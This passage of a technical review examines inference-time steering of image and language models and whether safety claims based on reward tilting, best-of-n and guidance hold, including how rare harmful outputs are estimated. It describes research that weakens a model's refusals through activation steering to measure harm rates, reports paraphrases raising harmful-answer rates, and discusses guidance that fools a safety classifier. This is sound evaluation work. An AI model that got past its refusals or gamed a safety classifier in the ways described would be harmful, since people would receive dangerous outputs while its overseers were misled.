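The test of tempering is more informative about sampling. Sequential Monte Carlo without tempering produced images with low ImageReward even with 32 particles, while 4 or 8 particles with tempering were enough for high scores on both the aesthetic reward and ImageReward. Tempering changes only the intermediate distributions, so at the same λ both versions converge to p* as the number of particles grows. If their results clearly differ, at least one of them is still far from p*. Convergence in the limit of many particles is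 therefore little evidence that a run with 32 particles samples from p*.

### Steering against best-of-n

Potaptchik and colleagues report that a single image steered with a meta flow map scored higher than best-of-1,000 sampling on several rewards, using a fraction of the compute. The base model had learned to generate ImageNet images from class labels alone, so when they steered it with a text-based preference reward, any match between the image and the prompt came from steering.

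Such a result shows that steering can reach rewards the base model rarely produces, but not that the outputs follow p*. If rewards are normally distributed, best-of-1,000 averages 3.24 standard deviations above the base model's mean, and an exact sampler beats it whenever λ times the standard deviation is greater than 3.24. A sampler that overshoots would beat it too. Training the flow map also takes separate compute.

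Liang and colleagues compared critic guidance, sequential Monte Carlo and best-of-n on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium that they had fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. The reward was HPSv2.1, another model of human preferences. On version 1.5, a single critic-guided image scored higher than best-of-n. On 3.5 Medium, a single guided image scored lower than best-of-n but higher than sequential Monte Carlo. Guiding n images and keeping the best gave the highest reward on both models.

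Best-of-n and sequential Monte Carlo take more compute than a single guided image because they use n candidates, although each guided step also computes the critic's gradient. The study again reports only reward. Sequential Monte Carlo may have scored lower because it was less accurate, or because its target distribution has a lower average reward than best-of-n's. The critic doesn't estimate h, so there is no reason to credit the guided method's high score to better sampling.

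### Best-of-n guidance

Best-of-n guidance, which Kim, Kim and colleagues introduced in 2026, generates N images together. At selected steps it predicts the finished version of each, finds the prediction with the highest reward, and pushes the other images toward it. It needs no reward gradient or extra completions.

On Stable Diffusion v1.5, with four images and a sampler that adds fresh noise, the best image's ImageReward averaged 0.742 with ordinary best-of-n, 0.826 with sequential Monte Carlo and 0.894 with the new method. With a deterministic sampler, sequential Monte Carlo scored 0.636, lower than best-of-n at 0.682. A likely reason is that copies of a particle stay identical without fresh noise. Across all the models, samplers and scores, best-of-n guidance came first in 29 of 36 comparisons.

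These are improvements in reward and prompt matching. Kim and colleagues connect the method to p* by proving that its push is the limit of a standard estimate of ∇ log h as λ goes to infinity. In that limit, the exact target contains only the outputs with the highest reward, so the theorem doesn't show that the method samples the target distribution for any finite λ. They also describe a softer version that keeps λ finite.

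The paper's comparison of guidance methods gives indirect evidence about sampling because it averages over all four images instead of picking the best. The GenEval benchmark checks whether a picture contains the requested objects, with the right counts, colours and positions. The times are for four images on one A100, except that the method in the second row generates five and discards the worst.

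| Method | ImageReward | GenEval | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | −0.001 | 0.426 | 7.1 |
| Best four of five | 0.180 | 0.453 | 8.8 |
| Universal Guidance | 0.326 | 0.355 | 58.4 |
| LiDAR | 0.384 | 0.478 | 13.4 |
| Best-of-n guidance | 0.506 | 0.511 | 8.1 |

Universal Guidance follows the gradient of the reward at the denoised prediction, much as DPS does. LiDAR estimates the exact steering term from a set of preview images that take little compute to generate, weighting each image by the exponential of its reward. The two methods have similar average ImageReward scores, but Universal Guidance's GenEval score is much lower than LiDAR's and is also below the unsteered model's.

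If both methods sampled reward-tilted distributions, the distributions would differ only in λ, and the small gap in ImageReward limits how different they could be. The gain from best-of-4 suggests that rewards for one prompt have a standard deviation of about 0.7. If those rewards are normally distributed, the two tilted distributions would have a total variation distance of at most about 0.04, and their GenEval scores could differ by no more than that. The actual gap is 0.12, three times this rough limit, so at least one of the methods was not close to the reward-tilted distribution for any λ. Universal Guidance is the more likely one, since it is the only method in the table that lowered GenEval.

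### Adaptive resampling

Gourabathina and colleagues found the same loss with another version of Stable Diffusion and another reward. Universal Guidance toward a CLIP score reduced GenEval from 45.3% to 40.4%. Their method, TrailMix, is a form of sequential Monte Carlo that generates a short preview from each particle before resampling. For each prompt, it picks the smallest steering strength that brings the weighted average reward of the previews to a chosen level. Easy prompts therefore get little steering and keep more of their original particles.

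Every method in the table except the unsteered model uses ImageReward for steering or selection, but separate evaluators score the results. "Rare" is a score for prompts that combine several unusual objects. Each cell gives the score for Stable Diffusion v1.4, then for the larger SDXL.

| Method | GenEval (%) | Rare (0–100) | Network evaluations | Reward evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 45.3 / 54.0 | 37.0 / 55.4 | 200 | 1 |
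| Best-of-4 | 53.9 / 63.0 | 46.4 / 62.7 | 800 | 4 |
| Best-of-8 | 56.3 / 69.2 | 52.3 / 62.7 | 1,600 | 8 |
| Feynman–Kac steering | 53.0 / 61.4 | 46.2 / 60.0 | 800 | 24 |
| LiDAR | 48.2 / 59.5 | 43.3 / 53.0 | 1,300 / 1,600 | 54 |
| TrailMix | 56.3 / 69.4 | 57.6 / 69.0 | 928 | 12 |

TrailMix matched best-of-8 on GenEval with 42% fewer network evaluations, and did better on rare combinations. Because the evaluators are separate from the steering reward, this is stronger evidence of useful improvement than a higher ImageReward would be. It still isn't evidence about p*, because TrailMix estimates the steering strength from four previews made with a shortened generation process and returns only the image with the highest reward.

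On v1.4, replacing the previews with one-step predictions reduced GenEval from 56.3% to 54.4%, while lengthening the previews from 8 to 16 steps brought no further gain. TrailMix scored lower than both best-of-n and Feynman–Kac steering with two particles, but higher than both with 4 to 64. With 16 particles, it scored about the same as the other two did with 64.

The rankings also vary between studies. With four images, LiDAR beat best-of-4 on GenEval by 0.549 to 0.525 in Kim and colleagues' tests, but lost by more than five percentage points in Gourabathina and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different versions of Stable Diffusion and different LiDAR settings. To compare methods under more similar conditions, *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) re-implements DPS, the Twisted Diffusion Sampler, Feynman–Kac steering and DAS in one codebase. The paper also introduces its own method, which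 reuses finished images to decide where to search next. When Gourabathina and colleagues tested this method on GenEval, it scored close to best-of-4 with about 15% more network evaluations.

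## What happens to safety claims when the sampler or the reward is wrong?

Suppose a developer steers a model with a safety reward and reports that its outputs are now safe. The report can be wrong because the sampler doesn't draw from p*, or because p* itself contains too many harmful outputs. Let g(x) be the true quality of an output, between 0 and 1, and let q be the distribution of the steered outputs. Then

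E_q[g] = E_p*[g] + (E_q[g] − E_p*[g]).

The first term depends on the reward and λ, and improving the sampler does not change it. The bracketed term is the sampler's contribution, and its size is at most the total variation distance between q and p*. The two errors can partly cancel. If the reward overrates some harmful outputs, a sampler that steers too weakly produces fewer of them than an exact one.

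### Exact sampling with a flawed reward

A reward model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about a few rare responses. Suppose one response in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top score of 1, while all the others correctly get 0.5. The root-mean-square error of the scores, over draws from the base model, is only 0.01. Best-of-100 returns the worthless response 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time. Exact sampling from p* also fails, returning it 1.5% of the time at λ = 10 and 69% of the time at λ = 20.

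Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much damage such errors can do. They measure it by the regret, which is how far a method's average true reward falls below that of some better distribution π. The regret is controlled by ε, the root-mean-square error of the reward model under the base model p, and the coverage C, the average of π(x)/p(x) over draws from π. C is large if the base model rarely produces the good responses.

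They prove that for any method, and any C of at least 16 that the base model allows, there are problems on which the regret is at least ¼ · √C · ε. For best-of-n, if rewards lie between 0 and R and n is large enough relative to C, the regret is at most a constant times

R · C · log(R/ε)/n + √n · ε.

The first term falls as n grows, because the draws are more likely to include a good response. The second term grows because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as probable as under the base model. The mean squared error over the selected responses can therefore reach nε².

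With the best choice of n, regret scales as ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n can't improve on this rate in general. For ε = 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times ε. Best-of-n reaches the better rate if π never makes any response much more probable than p does.

Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, replaces the weight exp(λr) with

max(0, (r − c)/b).

Here b sets the amount of caution and c makes the weights average 1. These weights solve the usual trade-off with the KL penalty replaced by a χ² penalty, which averages the squared change in probability. The weight grows only linearly with the reward, so one overrated response can't dominate. The algorithm estimates c from n draws, then runs rejection sampling with these weights. In the example above, setting b = 0.01 keeps the probability of the worthless response at about 0.5%, however many draws the sampler takes.

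With the right b, this method matches the lower bound up to a constant, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. The right b depends on ε and C, which are usually unknown, so a user has to tune it. Huang and colleagues also note that sometimes no λ gives the exponential tilt the same guarantee. So p* is sometimes the wrong distribution to aim for, even with a perfect sampler.

The table gives the percentage increase in accuracy over the unsteered model for both methods. The tests used the language model Phi-3-Mini, with 8,192 draws, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

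| Reward model | Best-of-n | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 5.6 ± 0.9 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 0.9 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n's accuracy rose at small n, then fell below that of no steering as n grew, while the reward model's score kept rising. With the stronger reward models, best-of-n and pessimism did about equally well. The table compares pessimism at its best b with best-of-n at a single large n, so it overstates pessimism's advantage over a well-tuned best-of-n.

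Another response to reward error is to check the reward against known answers. Wang and colleagues, whose target is p(x)^α exp(λ r(x)), choose α and λ by maximising the true reward on 200 calibration questions. They first tested this on multiple-choice science questions, where the answer is a single letter and the program can sample the target exactly. With no sampler error, this test isolates reward error better than most.

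One experiment paired an image-and-text model, 63.4% accurate by itself, with artificial reward models of varying accuracy. Following the reward alone gave exactly the accuracy of the reward model, however low. With calibrated weights and λ ≥ 0, a poor reward model lowered accuracy only to that of the image-and-text model alone. Allowing negative λ made even reward models below 40% accuracy helpful, because the answers they scored highly were fairly reliably wrong.

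On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues combined the log-probabilities of four language models in place of a reward. With Qwen2-1.5B as the base model, average accuracy rose from 44.1% to 64.2%, compared with 63.2% for the strongest best-of-n baseline. With Phi-3.5, it rose from 81.5% to 83.9%, below the strongest baseline's 84.5%. They did not test safety objectives, and I expect calibration to be harder for those because a failure that occurs once in a million outputs will usually be missing from the calibration data, so the data won't show that its reward is too high.

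### Does steering make harm rare?

Suppose 1% of the base model's outputs are harmful, and the reward subtracts R from each of them, with λR = 5. Exact tilting multiplies their weight by e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0067, so their share becomes

0.01 · e⁻⁵ / (0.99 + 0.01 · e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.007%.

In a million outputs, that is about 68 harmful ones instead of 10,000.

If the penalty comes from a yes/no verdict, gradient guidance doesn't achieve this reduction. The verdict has zero gradient almost everywhere, so plug-in guidance leaves the distribution unchanged, as in Dandapanthula and Boffi's mode-selection theorem, and 1% of outputs are still harmful. A developer who calculated 0.007% from the formula for p* would underestimate the rate of harmful outputs by a factor of almost 150.

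Gradient guidance is also an odd choice here, because rejection sampling is exact and accepts 99% of draws, so it needs only 1.01 draws per output. Best-of-2 returns a harmful output only if both draws are harmful, which happens 0.01% of the time. Steering during generation becomes attractive when most outputs are harmful, for instance after a malicious prompt. But if 99% are harmful, the same penalty leaves 40% harmful even under exact tilting, and rejection sampling needs 60 draws per output. λR is therefore of little use for judging safety without the rate of harmful outputs before steering.

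Real classifiers give smooth scores. Let c(x) be a classifier's estimate of the probability that x is harmful. The reward −R·c(x) then has a gradient, but it is weak where it matters most, when c is close to 1. Classifiers usually compute c by squashing an unbounded number, the logit, into the range from 0 to 1. At λR = 5, the push per unit of logit is 5c(1 − c), which is 1.25 at c = 0.5 and only 0.005 at c = 0.999. The reward log(1 − c) avoids this because its push per unit of logit is c.

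A smooth score gives guidance a usable gradient, but the errors in estimating h remain, so the 0.007% figure still doesn't apply. Guidance also moves samples in whatever direction lowers the score, which may fool the classifier without removing the harm.

For a yes/no verdict there is a better use of a smooth network. Train it on unfinished outputs to predict π(xₜ), the probability that the base model's finished output will be harmful. Since the reward takes only two values,

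h(xₜ) = 1 − (1 − e^(−λR)) · π(xₜ).

A perfect predictor would then give the exact push at every λ, even though the verdict has no useful gradient. But the predictor is hard to train for rare harms, because a million base outputs contain about 10,000 examples of a 1% harm and only about one of a one-in-a-million harm.

### Safe guidance for image models

One published method for images has nearly this form. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) extends to text an earlier image method called the safe denoiser, which assumes that the data split cleanly into safe and unsafe examples. The ordinary denoised prediction is an average over both kinds. If π is the probability that the clean image behind xₜ is unsafe, rearranging that average gives

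safe prediction = D + [π/(1 − π)] · (D − D_unsafe),

where D is the ordinary prediction and D_unsafe is the average over unsafe images only. Using the safe prediction at every step samples the base model's distribution given that the image is safe, which is the exact tilt for a yes/no verdict as λ goes to infinity.

The guarantee assumes that π and D_unsafe are correct. In practice, the method works from a collection of unsafe examples and assumes that safe data far outnumber unsafe data. It does not correct for kinds of harm missing from the collection.

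*Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) instead adjusts the prompt's numerical representation during generation, using a safety function of the denoised prediction. In its experiments, the method produced fewer unsafe images than competing methods, and its theory links the adjustment to a safety constraint on the model's distribution. But scoring the denoised prediction introduces an error similar to that in DPS. The experiments measured the sampler as run, so they don't establish that unsafe images appear at the rate an exact tilt would give.

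Safe Latent Diffusion uses prompts in place of a classifier. It starts with classifier-free guidance and subtracts a multiple of the difference between the score for a list of harmful concepts and the score without a prompt. This is guidance with a negative weight, so it has the same problem of tilting after adding noise rather than before. The multiple also changes with the prompt and the harmful concepts, so no single λ describes the target. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that this kind of guidance fails on models retrained to forget harmful concepts, so combining two safeguards doesn't necessarily add their effects.

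### Do steered outputs stay close to the base model?

Developers sometimes argue that steering is low-risk because its outputs stay close to those of a base model they have already tested. For rare failures, the strength of this argument depends on the sampler.

An event A, such as "the output contains working malware", has probability p(A) under the base model. Like any method that selects from n draws, best-of-n can raise this probability at most n-fold, because the chance that at least one draw is in A is 1 − (1 − p(A))ⁿ ≤ n·p(A). This bound doesn't depend on the reward, so it holds even if the reward model was designed to cause harm.

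For an exact tilt with rewards between 0 and B,

p*(A) = E_p[exp(λr) · 1_A] / Z ≤ e^(λB) · p(A),

where 1_A is 1 for outputs in A and 0 otherwise. The inequality holds because exp(λr) is at most e^(λB) and Z is at least 1. The same argument in reverse gives p*(A) ≥ e^(−λB) · p(A), so an exact tilt with a bounded reward can't remove a failure either. At λB = 5, it can't reduce any event's probability by more than a factor of 148.

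The first bound is weaker when a method selects text block by block. If the method generates m blocks and selects each from n candidates, the factor can reach nᵐ, which is about a billion for 8 candidates and 10 blocks.

Gradient guidance has no such bound by default. In the Gaussian example with base model N(0, 1), λ = 1 and a reward that peaks at 3, exact tilting makes no event more than 35 times as probable as under the base model. Outputs above 3 have a probability of 0.13% under the base model and 4.2% under p*. Plug-in guidance with k = 1 raises this to 73%, more than 500 times the base probability. With an imperfect score, guidance can also produce outputs that the base model never produces, and then no finite bound on the increase holds.

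If the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, a developer can limit how far guidance moves the output distribution from the unguided one. When a step has noise variance v and guidance shifts its mean by δ, the step adds |δ|²/(2v) to the KL divergence between guided and unguided paths. Capping the total over all steps also caps the KL divergence between guided and unguided outputs. Even if that divergence is small, the probabilities of rare events can change by a large factor.

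To see how large, suppose p(A) is one in a million and KL(q‖p) is 1 nat. Recording only whether an output is in A can't increase the divergence, so a = q(A) must satisfy

a · log(a/p(A)) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − p(A))) ≤ 1.

The largest solution is a ≈ 0.095, so the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to 9.5%. An exact tilt with a reward of 1 on A and 0 elsewhere reaches this limit at λ ≈ 11.6. Even at 0.1 nats, the probability can rise to 1.2%.

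Best-of-6 has a similar KL divergence, at most 0.96 nats, but it can't raise the event's probability above six in a million. KL divergence averages the log of the probability ratio over all outputs, so it can stay small even when the ratio for a rare output is very large. The largest ratio is therefore more useful for claims about rare failures.

### Can steered samples show how often a model fails?

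Evaluators also steer models toward harmful answers to find failures that ordinary testing would miss. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) stresses that finding a failure is different from estimating its probability. If a steered model gives harmful answers in 45% of samples, the rate for the unsteered model could be one in ten or one in a billion.

Weights can recover the unsteered rate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, draw k responses from a steered model q and compute

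(1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · harmful(xᵢ),

where harmful is 1 or 0. The average of this estimate is exactly the base model's rate of harm, provided that q can produce every harmful response that p can. No assumption about p* is necessary. The evaluator does need the probability of each response under both models, which a language model with accessible weights provides.

One method uses activation steering to weaken the model's refusals. To keep the steered model's distribution q close to the original model's distribution p, it mixes in the original model's token probabilities or switches back to the original model after a number of tokens. Its estimates matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

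Angell and colleagues gave several safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it picked the most likely token at each step. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%. Harmless-looking changes of wording also had a large effect. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst of 25 paraphrases.

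The smallest estimates are less reliable. Angell and colleagues report one rate of 5 × 10⁻¹², but they excluded from the comparison any request that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 direct samples. The check therefore covers only rates of roughly one in 10,000 and above.

A single estimate can also be unreliable even when the estimator is unbiased. Suppose a model has two kinds of failure, each with a rate of 0.5%, and the steered model produces the first kind often but the second only once in a million samples. If each evaluation run draws 1,000 samples, then in 999 runs out of 1,000 the evaluator will see no failure of the second kind and will report about 0.5%. In the remaining run, one sample has a weight of 5,000, which raises the estimate by 500 percentage points. The average over all runs is the correct 1%, but almost every evaluator would report about half of that and couldn't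 detect the error from their samples.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, run many generations from the base model instead of a steered one. Their method pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished texts into bins. It then copies texts in sparse bins and drops texts in crowded ones, while keeping each bin's total weight fixed. The weighted estimate is unbiased for any number of texts and any choice of bins; good bins only reduce its spread.

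A comparison of methods on a toxic-story task used 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. A direct count over about a million stories gave a rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵.

| Method | Mean estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Spread between runs (× 10⁻⁵) | Runs with no toxic story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, random bins | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% |
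| Weighted ensemble, bins by reward | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, bins by activations, then reward | 1.25 | 2.07 | 5.9% |

The spread is better evidence than the last mean's closeness to the reference, which Liu and colleagues emphasise. The reference is based on only about 13 toxic stories, and with this much spread, 40 runs can't separate the means. Direct sampling with the same budget would have a spread of about 2.9, and only the last method in the table has a smaller one. However, direct sampling would find no toxic stories in 84% of runs.

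A test on jailbreak requests shows how steering can hide failures. When sampled directly on requests about illegal goods, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 0.25% of the time, so 1,024 ordinary samples should contain two or three. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo with the same number of samples found none in any of five runs.

Changing the definition of harm causes a related problem. Liu and colleagues collected samples for one toxicity threshold, then reused them for a lower threshold that counts more stories as toxic. The direct rate at the lower threshold was 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The estimates from twisted sequential Monte Carlo and from Angell and colleagues' method were both about 60% too low, because their samples were concentrated on the old definition. The weighted ensemble's estimate, using activation-based bins, was within 2% of the direct rate.

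All of these estimates measure how often a judge flags an output, and when failures are rare, the judge's wrong flags can outnumber its correct ones. If the true failure rate is one in 10,000 and the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, more than 90% of the flagged outputs are harmless. Drawing more samples estimates the flag rate more precisely but doesn't correct the judge's errors.

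### Guarantees for steered language models

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit on average harm, as measured by a model c, and steers with the reward r − w·c, where w is the weight on harm. Under the exact tilt, average harm falls as w rises, so a simple search using weighted samples from the base model can find the w that just meets the limit.

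The guarantee assumes exact sampling from this tilt, but the experiments used best-of-n and several token-by-token methods. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the token-by-token methods may not sample from the tilt and call their use of w there a heuristic. They treat best-of-n as covered by the theory, but in general it isn't. Suppose 10% of responses have reward 1 and cost 1, and the rest have 0 for both. With λ = 1 and a cost limit of 0.2, the correct penalty weight is w ≈ 0.19. The costly responses still have the higher net reward, so best-of-4 returns one 34% of the time and best-of-16 81% of the time, though the limit allows only 20%.

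In the paper's tests with two 3-billion-parameter models, best-of-n met the limit at the calibrated penalty weight. This is useful evidence for those settings, but it was measured, not derived from the theorem. A second theorem bounds the error in w, with constants that grow exponentially. If the largest reward, the largest total penalty and λ all equal 1, bringing one term of the bound below a tenth of the largest cost takes about 240 million completions per prompt, though actual calibration may need far fewer.

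The results also depend on the judge. Scores from separate reward and cost models showed a clear trade-off as w changed, while GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly moved for best-of-n. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT merges helpfulness and harmlessness into one judgment of quality, because its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. That is plausible, but the ratings would also stay flat if the improvement were mainly in the cost models' scores.

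*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes the most strongly worded safety claim. Its method, InferenceGuard, gives each response a safety budget and tracks how much remains. In the theory, a response that exhausts the budget has infinite cost, so if the best policy has a finite average cost, it exhausts the budget with probability zero and is therefore safe "almost surely".

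The theorem's guarantee holds for the optimal policy. Ji and colleagues ran a beam search, which repeatedly draws several continuations and keeps the ones that a learned critic rates highest. Their search also replaces the theorem's infinite penalty with a large finite one. On Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, it kept 91.04% of responses within budget, so about 9% broke a constraint that the optimal policy never breaks. On Beaver-7B-v3, which had safety training, it kept 100% within budget. If that result covers all 3,400 test prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,100 at 95% confidence.

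A system can easily guarantee that every output passes a cost model by checking the finished response and returning a refusal if it fails. The theorem doesn't address the harder problem of whether the cost model recognises harm. In these experiments, the same cost model defined the constraint and measured success.

### What a report on a steered system would have to state

To check a claim that a system samples p*, a reader needs the base model, λ, and the reward with its scale and range. The reader also needs the sampler as the developer ran it, including the number of completions or particles, any rescaling of the gradient, the steps at which guidance acts, and whether the system returns only its best candidate. A theorem about exact sampling supports the claim only when combined with a measured distance from the target, such as the two-sided bounds on log Z.

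A paper that claims harm is rare after steering should also report the harm rate before steering, the number of outputs examined, and the error rates of the judge that flags harmful outputs, measured against human labels. The judge should be different from the steering reward. If none of N independent outputs is harmful, the data rule out only harm rates above about 3/N at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million outputs with no failures, or a weighted estimate.

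If the report claims that the steered model stays close to the base model, it should bound how much any event's probability can grow. Best-of-n sampling always has such a bound, and exact sampling from the tilted distribution has one if the reward is bounded. A developer who uses gradient guidance would have to derive a bound for the particular sampler or drop the claim for rare events.

A safety report that estimates failure rates from steered samples should give the weights, the spread over repeated runs and the number of runs that found no failures. Evaluators should also compare the estimates with direct counts for a failure common enough to count, and use more than one steering method, because one method may find a kind of failure that another misses.
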